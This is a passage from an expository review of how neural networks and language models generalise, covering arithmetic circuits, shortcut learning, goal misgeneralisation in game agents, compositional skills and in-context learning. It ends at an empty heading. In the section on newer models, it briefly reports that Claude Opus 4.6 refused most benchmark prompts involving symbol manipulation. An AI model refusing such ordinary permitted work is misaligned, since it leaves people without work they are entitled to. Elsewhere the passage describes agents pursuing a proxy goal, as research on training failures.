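Later work makes the contrast with algorithms less sharp. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews evidence that language models represent numbers with waves, as the small networks do, and place them on a helix that the models use for addition. A slow wave gives a number's approximate size, and a fast one can track its last digit, so some of Nikankin and colleagues' rules may be partial views of a more regular system. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that waves are only part of the mechanism. Still, modular multiplication is a reason not to rule out a more regular system, because its neat algorithm looked disordered until someone chose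 the right way to view it.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found something between a heuristic and an algorithm in Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The model writes a sum from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the amount passed to the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. The model appears to estimate this continuous amount with some noise. If the true value is 1.98 and the estimate is 2.01, the model carries 2 instead of 1, and the digit is one too high. This explains why errors on long sums are so often off by exactly one.

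Heuristics can also generalise across different forms of the same problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that a core set of neurons in three Llama models handled the same calculation as an equation, as Python code and as a word problem. When a model got a problem right in one form and wrong in another, copying these neurons' activity from the correct form to the incorrect one fixed more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The overlap between the sets of neurons used for each form is better evidence of generalisation than this figure, because the answer is already readable in those neurons' layers and the copied activity may simply contain it.

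How a model splits numbers into tokens may decide which mechanism it learns. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that read numbers up to some limit as single tokens, and they note that digit-by-digit models might work differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) supports this with models that learned addition from scratch. Those that had to produce the answer in several tokens developed circular representations, while the outcome for single-token answers varied with the optimiser.

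### From toy tasks to large models

Some findings from toy tasks hold for larger networks. In the follow-up study *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) trained networks of 12,000, 1 million and 50 million weights on the same arithmetic tables. All 12 runs at each size learned plain modular addition, but the median delay grew with size, from 700 passes to 900 and then 2,300. When withheld rows made some answers impossible to infer, no network significantly exceeded the accuracy limit calculated from the data. The effect of weight decay was less stable, as the decline that the earlier study found at high settings disappeared when the networks trained from scratch.

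Every table in that study had only 100 entries, though, so it shows the effect of enlarging the network but not the task. *Grokking* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. The researchers trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 and, after it generalised, could bypass its middle layers with almost no loss of accuracy. They take this as a sign that grokking extends to large language models, but the experiment is still a toy case because the network, though large, was trained on only one small table.

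Experiments on toy tasks show that gradient descent can build an exact procedure, and that test accuracy can stay flat while the network progresses towards one. They give little reason to expect the same sudden switch in a language model. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation requires a gap between memorising circuits, which are learned quickly, and general ones, which are learned slowly. Training on ordinary text favours many circuits that differ in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Nikankin and colleagues observed arithmetic rules building up gradually, as one would expect without such a gap.

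## Which rule a network learns when several fit the data

Ordinary addition and a function that adds normally but returns zero for sums above 198 agree on every pair of two-digit numbers. When two rules agree throughout the training distribution, neither the training loss nor a test set from the same distribution can show which one the network has learned.

### Two rules with the same score

Suppose an engineer trains a network to tell cows from camels using 500 photographs of each. Of the cows, 475 stand on grass and 25 on sand. The numbers are reversed for the camels, so the background predicts the label in 95% of the pictures. The network could learn to go by the background or by the animal's shape. We assume it would misread the shape in 5% of the pictures because the animal is distant or partly hidden.

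| Test pictures | Background matches label | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Pairing reversed | 5% | 5% | 95% |

The two rules get the same score on the ordinary test. Even if the shape rule were perfect, the network would not necessarily learn it, because using the background and memorising the 50 exceptions would fit the training pictures equally well. A network that did this would score about 95% on the ordinary test, which would look like a good result.

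A shortcut is a rule that works on the training distribution for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many functions may do well on ordinary test data, but only some of them match the intended solution. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many functions with equally good scores on held-out data.

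A different problem arises when the shortcut scores better than the intended rule. If the network misread the shapes of 10% of the animals, the background rule would score five points higher, and training would favour it. D'Amour and colleagues describe a real network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show, in which case the most accurate function on that data had to use the ink.

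Retraining with different random seeds helps to show whether the data favour a shortcut or the training procedure is underspecified. Every run should have the same defect in the first case, while in the second, runs that score the same on ordinary test data can behave differently on shifted inputs. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in all the applications they examined, including medical imaging, language and health records.

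### The coin at the end of the level

Reinforcement learning has a version of the same problem. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

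In goal misgeneralisation, an agent's skills carry over to a new setting, but its behaviour there fits a different goal from the one that training rewarded. Success rates can make this look like partial success. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% in which an agent that couldn't see the coin would have hit it by accident.

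### Simple problems with changed numbers

A language model's training data are too broad for anyone to list the rules that fit them. Researchers can instead change a question in ways that should not matter and check whether the model still answers correctly. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues did this with a family puzzle in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026). Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, since Alice is also his sister.

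The team used four pairs of small numbers and ran each version at least 30 times per model and prompt. GPT-4 nearly always answered correctly when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had one brother and four sisters. On average, GPT-4o answered 59% correctly, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most of the other models scored below 40%, and many never gave a right answer.

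Control questions used the same families but asked, for example, how many girls there were in total, which is also M + 1. Models that had failed the original puzzle did well on these, and the large swings mostly disappeared, so the models could read the numbers, add one and count Alice as a girl. They couldn't reliably combine these steps. The controls partly address the concern in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) that most studies of this kind can't separate sensitivity to wording from other difficulties, such as multi-step reasoning.

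High scores on the original puzzle could also be misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released after the puzzle became public, solved nearly every version of it but did badly on a similar puzzle. In that one, Alice has three sisters, her brother Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The team suspected that the original had leaked into the training data. To show that leakage could produce this pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original. Its accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100% on most versions of that puzzle but stayed poor on the similar one.

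Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better, but their accuracy still fluctuated. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%. A 32-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 0.3%, despite scoring 94% on MATH-500, a much harder test. OpenAI's o1-preview was more stable, though on a harder puzzle about circles of colleagues it scored below 60% for one choice of number and above 80% for another. The paper lists o3-mini among the strongly fluctuating models in one place but calls its fluctuations weak in another.

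Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that they tried few variations. The newest core model they list, o3-mini, dates from January 2025, so the study is good evidence about that generation of models but little evidence about current ones.

### Whether newer models still fail

Newer models cope much better with changes of this kind, though unevenly. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and every other model tested except Gemini 3.0 Pro lost at least 6.5 points when the numbers in school mathematics problems were changed and irrelevant context was added. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the presentation of mathematics problems in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while some open-weight models scored zero on certain alterations. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so its score is poor evidence of how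 it reasons.

Chatbots still get some everyday questions wrong when a requirement is unstated. In February 2026, people noticed that chatbots recommended walking to a car wash 50 metres away, although the car has to be there too. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 tasks with hidden impossibilities, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of tasks. The researchers selected tasks that made models fail, so the results don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. When the misleading framing was removed, models could often state the relevant fact, so in those cases they had the knowledge but had not applied it.

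A correct answer to a trick question can also fit more than one rule. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Model Says Walk* that a model asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash may choose to drive because the car must be there, or because driving is its usual cautious answer. The two rules give different answers if the person only wants to buy a gift card there. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the requirement and reverses the right choice. A model that tracks the requirement would choose the cautious option whenever the requirement applies and never when it doesn't.

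| | Cautious option, requirement applies | Cautious option, requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first on an ordinary test, which uses only the first column, but it came fourth of ten when both columns were used. The human figures are slightly inflated because the team also used the raters' agreement to decide which scenarios to keep.

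Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash for seven open-weight models. In all seven, the preference for walking fell with distance along much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need to bring the car only shifted the curve towards driving. Six models still preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer because it had only a weak preference for walking, even for coffee 10 metres away.

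So models from the first half of 2026 still sometimes used the wrong rule, though the best were close to the human raters on the paired scenarios. None of these studies covers models released since July 2026.

### Whether success on one shift predicts success on another

A model that passes one test on shifted data may not have learned the right rule. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives some support for inferring that it has, since it found that image models with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to have higher accuracy on shifted data, with a few exceptions. But this correlation could make any two shifted tests appear to agree, because better models do better on both.

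Boglioni and colleagues removed this common factor. They used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models on up to 128 examples from one of two standard data sets, MNLI or SNLI, and tested them repeatedly during training on that data set and seven others. Their calculation has three steps:

1. For each shifted test, fit a curve that predicts accuracy from ordinary accuracy at the same point in training.
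2. Subtract the prediction from the actual accuracy. If the curves predict 70% and 60% on two tests and the model gets 74% and 63%, the remainders are +4 and +3 points.
3. Correlate the two sets of remainders across training. This partial correlation is positive if the model tends to beat its predictions on both tests at the same time.

The models tested were OPT (2.7 to 30 billion weights), OLMo 2 (7 to 32 billion) and the newer SmolLM (3 billion). None did well on every dataset. After fine-tuning on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI, but only 49.7% on PAWS, a set of deceptive sentence pairs where guessing scores 50%.

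The partial correlations followed no overall pattern. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the correlation between SNLI and PAWS was −0.57 for the largest OPT model but +0.78 for SmolLM. Changing the training set could also reverse the sign. For SmolLM, the correlation between PAWS and WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to, was +0.30 after training on MNLI and −0.58 after training on SNLI. Larger models did not have consistently stronger correlations.

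SmolLM was more consistent than the OPT model of similar size, with higher average correlations and higher accuracy on most tests, but it scored only 52.6% on science questions after fine-tuning on MNLI. Some of the disagreement between tests may be noise, because the fitted curves explained only about 62% of the variation on average. The study also covers a single task and no model above about 32 billion weights. Its results are still a good reason to distrust any claim of robustness based on one shifted test.

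### Why one rule wins, and when varied data helps

When two rules fit the training data equally well, which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape, although nothing in its training had favoured either.

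Networks often learn whichever rule is easier to learn. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises evidence that image classifiers tend to use easy features, such as background or texture, over those that define the object, as long as the easy features give correct labels. In reinforcement learning, Langosco and colleagues suggest that a substitute for the intended goal may also be easier to learn because it offers more frequent feedback. They rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every one was useful. When keys became plentiful, the agent still tended to gather them all before opening the remaining chests.

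More varied data determines which rule a network learns only if it includes enough cases where the rules give different answers. CoinRun's training levels varied in layout and obstacles, which taught the agent to cope with new levels, but the coin was always at the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), even an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere.

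However, a few exceptions are not always enough. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region around the top right corner. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner still brought it close to the cheese, so it lost little reward by using the shortcut. With a fixed set of photographs, a network may also memorise the exceptions, as in the cow and camel example. Balancing the backgrounds would make the shortcut useless, since it would then be right only half the time.

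This remedy works only if the engineer knows which features to vary, or collects data broad enough to vary them by chance. Llama was fine-tuned on many versions of the Alice puzzle with different numbers but the same template, and what it learned did not extend to the puzzle about Alice and Bob.

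## Whether learned skills recombine

A model that applies the right rule to changed numbers may still lack *compositional generalisation*, the ability to combine skills it learned separately. *Length generalisation* is the ability to solve problems that need more steps than any in training, such as adding 40 numbers after training on at most ten numbers at a time. Long problems often also contain new combinations of skills, so a single score can measure both abilities at once.

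### New combinations and longer chains

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied skill composition with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They trained small Qwen models by reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers, then tested them on longer ones. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, the models solved 68–75% of five-number puzzles and 41–45% of six-number puzzles at least once.

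In one test of new combinations, the training puzzles excluded the pattern A/B + C and all its four-number extensions. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned to produce these patterns anyway. Before training, it could already write expressions of this form, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them.

The arrangement of the parts mattered more than their number. To make 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6, a player can use 6 / (1 − 3/4). A model writing this from left to right has to commit to dividing 6 before it has written the complicated part, 1 − 3/4. When the smallest model used four-number division patterns, 61% of its answers were right for patterns of this kind, 77% when the complicated part came first, and 88% when the two sides were equally complicated. For the model with 7 billion weights, the figures were 80%, 83% and 91%.

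### An old challenge to neural networks

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", because both thoughts use the same parts and the same rules for combining them. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that the neural networks of the time did not explain why people who have one such ability also have the other.

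In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a data set for testing whether networks can recombine what they have learned. It pairs simple commands with sequences of actions, so "jump twice" is paired with two jumps. A person who learns a new verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice". The networks they tested did well on commands randomly withheld from training but often failed when a familiar word appeared in new combinations.

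In 2023, Lake and Baroni responded to the challenge with meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Word meanings changed from task to task, so the network had to infer them from a few examples and then combine them. A standard network could therefore learn to be systematic, but it needed training designed for that purpose. In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) note that special architectures and altered training data have also produced good results on SCAN, but that researchers still don't agree on the best architecture for such tasks.

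### New maps and longer routes

*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used shortest routes on grid maps to test generalisation to new settings separately from generalisation to longer chains of steps. Small transformers first trained on random walks over all the maps, which taught them which points were neighbours. They then trained on shortest routes on only one map. Given a start and a destination, a model had to write the whole route as compass directions, with no reasoning in between.

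The models had learned the layout of the other maps from the random walks but had never trained on shortest routes there. They still found a shortest route on these maps more than 90% of the time when it was no longer than the routes in training. On longer routes, their success rate fell sharply, even on the map where they had trained on shortest routes.

The models may fail on longer routes because there are more places to go wrong, or because they can handle each stretch but not join the stretches together. To test which, the team split each long route into two parts, both within the training length, and asked the model for each part separately.

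| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on a part | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both parts solved | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route solved | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Whole route solved, among those with both parts solved | 81.1% | 58.9% |

As the routes got longer, the share for which the model solved both parts fell by only 5 percentage points. Among the routes where it solved both parts, however, its success rate on the whole route fell by 22 points. Tong and colleagues call this *recursive instability*, meaning that a learned rule becomes less reliable when the model has to apply it many times in one answer. The comparison slightly overstates the problem, because cutting a route in two also gives the model a point along the way.

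Adding a few training routes slightly longer than the target length largely fixed the problem at that length. Routes of 32 or 34 steps, equal to about 1% of the training data, raised success on 30-step routes to nearly 90%. Adding shorter routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even at 12% of the data, and adding 80-step routes made performance worse. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but never beat the best result from fine-tuning on correct routes. Sampling ten routes and keeping the shortest raised success, but success still declined with length.

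These results may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning helped a vision-language model generalise partly to routes of six or more steps, longer than those in its training.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, errors on different steps are independent, and a single error ruins the answer. The chance of completing n steps correctly is then pⁿ. With p = 0.99, the model succeeds on about 37% of 100-step tasks. With p = 0.999, it succeeds on about 90% of 100-step tasks and 37% of 1,000-step tasks. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the model handle tasks about ten times as long with the same success rate.

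The formula overestimates success if steps get harder as the answer grows. In the shortest-path experiment, multiplying the success rates for the two parts of a 31–40 step route gives about 80%, but the models solved only 53% of the whole routes.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps underestimates a model's chance of completing a long task if the model can correct its own errors. A model that makes an error on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps if it can't repair any errors. If it repairs nine out of ten, its effective error rate falls to 0.1% and its chance of completing them rises to 90%.

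The formula also assumes that the model attempts every step. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at the reasoning behind DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to matrix problems. On the easiest problems, about 65% of the reasoning was actual calculation. On the hardest, the share was below 40%, and guesses about the answer had replaced the calculation. Yet the calculations the model did carry out were more accurate on the harder problems, so accumulated arithmetic errors can't be the whole explanation. Across the benchmark's easiest problems, about 38% of wrong responses had reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

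### More data or more combinations

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether scale enables models to recombine learned skills. Redhardt and colleagues (2025) found that larger models and more data can lead to success on unseen combinations of tasks, but only if the training data cover the possible tasks well enough, according to a summary by He, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*.

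Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to identify two properties of an image, such as a digit and its colour. They varied the amount of training data separately from the number of combinations it contained. When the training data had three digits and three colours, but showed each digit in only two of the colours, accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78 points when a digit appeared in its missing colour.

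Giving the networks four times as many images of the same combinations left accuracy on unseen combinations 60–80 percentage points below accuracy on familiar ones. In that experiment, however, each value of one property appeared with only one value of the other. If every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, a network can recognise 3s by colour alone, and more images of red 3s can't correct that. Adding combinations provides stronger evidence. Once training covered more than about three quarters of the possible combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most of the data sets.

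The networks that did well represented each image as roughly the sum of two parts, one for each property. If this structure were exact, a network could work out a new combination by arithmetic on its internal representations:

blue square = red square − red circle + blue circle

Uselis and colleagues prove that a network with such a structure, and enough independent directions in which to store the values, can recognise every combination after seeing each value in two. But in their experiments, networks needed far more than two combinations to learn the structure. Large pretrained image models had only partly learned it. The best of them recognised some properties in new combinations with over 90% accuracy but did much worse on others.

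COGITAO gives a more negative result. Its tasks apply operations such as moving and rotating to coloured objects on a grid, and the network receives the names of the operations in order. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained four kinds of network on single operations and some pairs. The networks solved 17–81% of new examples of the trained pairs, but at most 0.1% of examples of untrained pairs. They often carried out an operation from training even when the instructions named a different one. More examples and longer training didn't help, and larger networks didn't help substantially. The main networks had only about 1 million weights, so this is weak evidence about networks thousands of times larger.

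Variety also helped in the shortest-path study. With the same limited number of training examples, models succeeded 94% of the time on new maps when every example had a different start and destination, but only 82% of the time when the examples covered fewer pairs, with up to 32 solutions to each. Tong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights on about 1,000 physics problems. Accuracy rose from 68% to 77% when the problems covered as many different sets of arithmetic operations as possible, but only to 70% with fewer problems and ten solutions to each.

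These findings are compatible if scale helps mainly by adding new combinations. A larger collection of text or images usually adds them, but slowly, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Uselis and colleagues found that many pairs of common adjectives and nouns, such as "tiny" and "seat", appear rarely or never in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images.

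### Whether reinforcement learning teaches composition

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only a check of the final answer, so a model might learn from it to combine skills without being shown how. Yuan and colleagues concluded that this is possible in work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Their models learned to nest operations on strings of letters, applying one to the output of another.

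OMEGA provides contrary evidence. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of mathematical skills, teaching each skill separately, and then tested it on problems that needed both. One pair was finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The combined problem was to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factorise as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

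Training greatly improved the separate skills, but scores on the combined problems usually rose only slightly. In one case, training improved the separate skills by nearly 70 points, yet the combined score didn't rise at all. The two most successful pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points on the combined problems, and these gains shrank when the team replaced either skill with a less closely related one.

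The models in OMEGA never practised combined problems. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) included them in reinforcement learning, using arithmetic modulo 11 with scrambled names for the numbers. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. A small Qwen model first learned both types from worked solutions. One version was also given two-part problems, in which the answer to one part feeds into the next.

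Both versions then practised problems with three to five parts. The one that had seen two-part examples improved substantially, but the other didn't improve at all, even though it had learned the separate skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

A difference in the starting models could explain the conflict. Reinforcement learning can strengthen whatever worked, but it has nothing to build on unless the model occasionally solves a combined problem, even by luck. The Countdown experiment fits this explanation, because the model could already write the missing patterns and had practised other combinations. Nobody has yet tested it by running both sets of tasks from the same starting models.

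### Training on whole tasks or on their parts

He and colleagues compared practice on single skills with practice on combined skills, using operations on lists, search trees and other ways of storing data. A single-skill task might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might start from that result and ask the model to delete the item at position 0, then insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

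One copy of Qwen3-4B was trained on single operations and another on combined tasks, for the same number of steps. The copy trained on single operations often improved on them but gained little on combined tasks. The copy trained on combined tasks improved on both, and usually matched the other copy on single operations. The gap was widest on tasks that required merging results from separate branches of a calculation, where the score of the copy trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew. The comparison somewhat favours combined training, since each combined problem uses several operations.

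He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound that, unlike pⁿ, does not require errors to be independent:

chance of failing a combined task ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single-skill tasks, and C measures how well single-skill training covers the situations that come up in combined tasks. Each situation has a ratio, which is the sum of its probabilities at every step of a combined task divided by its probability in single-skill training. C is the largest of these ratios.

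If the mix of situations is the same in single-skill training and combined tasks, C equals the number of steps. For a 20-step task and an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of failure is at most 2%. If one situation is ten times as common in combined tasks, C rises to 200 and the bound to 20%. If a situation never occurs in single-skill training, as can happen when branches merge, the bound gives no guarantee.

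Errors don't accumulate in the other direction, from combined tasks to single skills. A model that gets the first step of a combined task wrong will usually fail the whole task, so a low failure rate on combined tasks implies a low error rate on first steps. The same is true only of single-skill tasks that resemble those first steps. Practice on combined tasks also helped only modestly with tasks that needed new skills, and how far such gains extend to other subjects is a separate question.

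In the same experiments, models fine-tuned on worked solutions did well at the trained lengths but much worse on longer problems, while models trained with reinforcement learning declined less. Reinforcement learning had no such advantage in the shortest-path experiments. He and colleagues started from a pretrained language model that could reason in writing, whereas the shortest-path models were small and had to answer directly, so neither result shows which method is better in general.

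### Breaking long tasks into short ones

Written reasoning lets a model record intermediate results and so break a long problem into shorter ones. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) tested whether this helps models with problems longer than those they trained on. They built a set of 23 million logic statements and fine-tuned language models to judge whether each was true. Some models learned to write a proof first, and others to answer directly. All of them trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and were tested on statements with longer proofs.

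Writing proofs generally helped on families of problems with many different statements and fairly short proofs, but hurt on narrow families with long proofs. On a version of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole, a model with 7 billion weights did up to 50 points better when it answered directly than when it wrote a proof. Models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary errors, but they often failed to finish the deepest problems. They had learned to imitate proofs produced by a search program, so the result may not carry over to models that develop their own style of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

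As a written solution gets longer, all of it has to stay in the model's input, so the input looks less and less like anything in training. A harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions, can avoid this. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied a harness called a Recursive Language Model, which keeps a long document outside the model's input. The model writes a short program that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the answers. A document eight times as long needs more calls, but each call can still resemble the training data.

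The team trained Qwen3-30B by reinforcement learning on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With this harness, performance on the short and long versions rose together. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short tasks but improved much less on the long ones. Simpler harnesses also worked when ordinary code could solve the problem, for example by searching for a phrase, but did poorly when the model had to read and judge many separate passages. With one of them, the model learned habits that suited only short documents, such as reading a fixed portion of the text.

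The benefit also depended on whether the new task could be divided in a familiar way. On eight harder benchmarks, where tasks did not divide in the same way as the training tasks, the same short-task training raised the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, only from 46.1 to 48.5. Fine-tuning it on artificial tasks raised the score to 58.5. The team designed those tasks with knowledge of the benchmarks, so this gain shows that a model can learn suitable ways to divide a task, but not that it can discover them for unfamiliar tasks.

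A further experiment chained four tasks, with each answer unlocking the next. The fine-tuned model solved these tasks 97.5% of the time on their own, so if errors were independent, it would complete about 90% of the chains. It completed 55.2%, even with two attempts at each task. After more training to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of itself, it completed 77.5%. Suggesting this method in the prompt, without the extra training, lowered the rate from 55.2% to 47.2%.

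## How a prompt changes which function a model computes

A prompt can change what a language model does without changing any of its weights. If the prompt is "sea → mer, dog → chien, house →", the model will probably continue with "maison". If the pairs are "sea → SEA, dog → DOG", the same model will probably write "HOUSE". Neither prompt includes a rule, so the model has to infer it from the examples, which is called in-context learning. The examples may select a function that the model learned in training, as they probably do here, or they may let it work out a new one.

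### From attention to a changed output

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, which every layer updates. Each attention head scores how well the current token matches each earlier one, then copies information to the current token, mainly from those with the highest scores. Training fixes how the head calculates the scores, but their values depend on the prompt.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads can work together to continue a pattern. Suppose the prompt is "blick 7 wug 4 blick", and each made-up word is a single token:

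1. A head in an early layer copies into each token some information about the token before it. The 7 now carries a sign that it followed "blick", and the 4 that it followed "wug".
2. At the second "blick", a head in a later layer searches for tokens that followed "blick" and finds the 7.
3. This head copies the 7 forward, which makes 7 more probable as the next token.

The later head is an induction head. It depends on the earlier one because the 7 and the second "blick" have no information in common at first, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

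In the language models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also gained most of their ability to use context. The team measured this ability by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Disabling the heads greatly reduced this ability in small models, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

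Later work suggests that function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task as a whole, matter more than induction heads for learning a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, giving ten examples in each prompt. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task and inserted the average into a prompt with shuffled answers. If this made the right answer more probable, the head carried information about the task.

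Disabling the function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Some heads belong to both groups, so the researchers also disabled induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion weights, this reduced accuracy only about as much as disabling random heads did. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models, which explains much of the disagreement. The two mechanisms may still be connected, since many function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training.

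Some induction heads copy meanings instead of tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models use these heads to translate words and use token-level heads to repeat nonsense strings. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. So in the French example, some heads probably pass on the meaning of "house" while others pass on a representation of the task, and later layers combine the two to produce "maison".

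### Two predictors for the same prompt

Because nobody can list all the tasks in a language model's training text, researchers train small transformers on tasks they have chosen, often linear functions. The prompt gives some points on a line, with a little random noise, and the network predicts y for a new x.

Suppose every line passes through the origin and the training tasks had only two slopes, 1 and −1. A prompt contains the points (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), and the model has to predict y at x = 3.

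A *memorising predictor* considers only the slopes from training. It gives each slope a weight according to how well it fits the examples:

weight of a slope ∝ exp(−sum of squared errors / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, set to 0.25. Slope 1 misses the two points by 0.5 and 1, so its squared errors add up to 1.25. Slope −1 misses them by 1.5 and 3, so its squared errors add up to 11.25. The odds in favour of slope 1 are e²⁰, or about 500 million to one, so the predictor's output is almost exactly 3.

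A *general predictor* works from the whole family of tasks that the training slopes came from. If that family is a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 1, the best estimate is

slope = sum of xy / (sum of x² + σ²) = 2.5 / 5.25 ≈ 0.48

The answer is then 1.43, close to the 1.5 that an exact fit would give. The σ² in the formula pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. Statisticians call this method ridge regression.

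Both predictors follow Bayes' rule. They start with a prior, which gives the probability of each task before any examples, and update it using the prompt. The memorising predictor's prior covers only the tasks seen in training, while the general predictor's covers the whole family. The memorising predictor does better on familiar tasks. Given (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.9), noisy points from a line of slope 1, it still predicts 3, while the general predictor predicts 2.86. Because training uses only familiar tasks, the memorising predictor has the lower training loss, so something else must explain why a network would learn the general one.

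### Task diversity, fit and complexity

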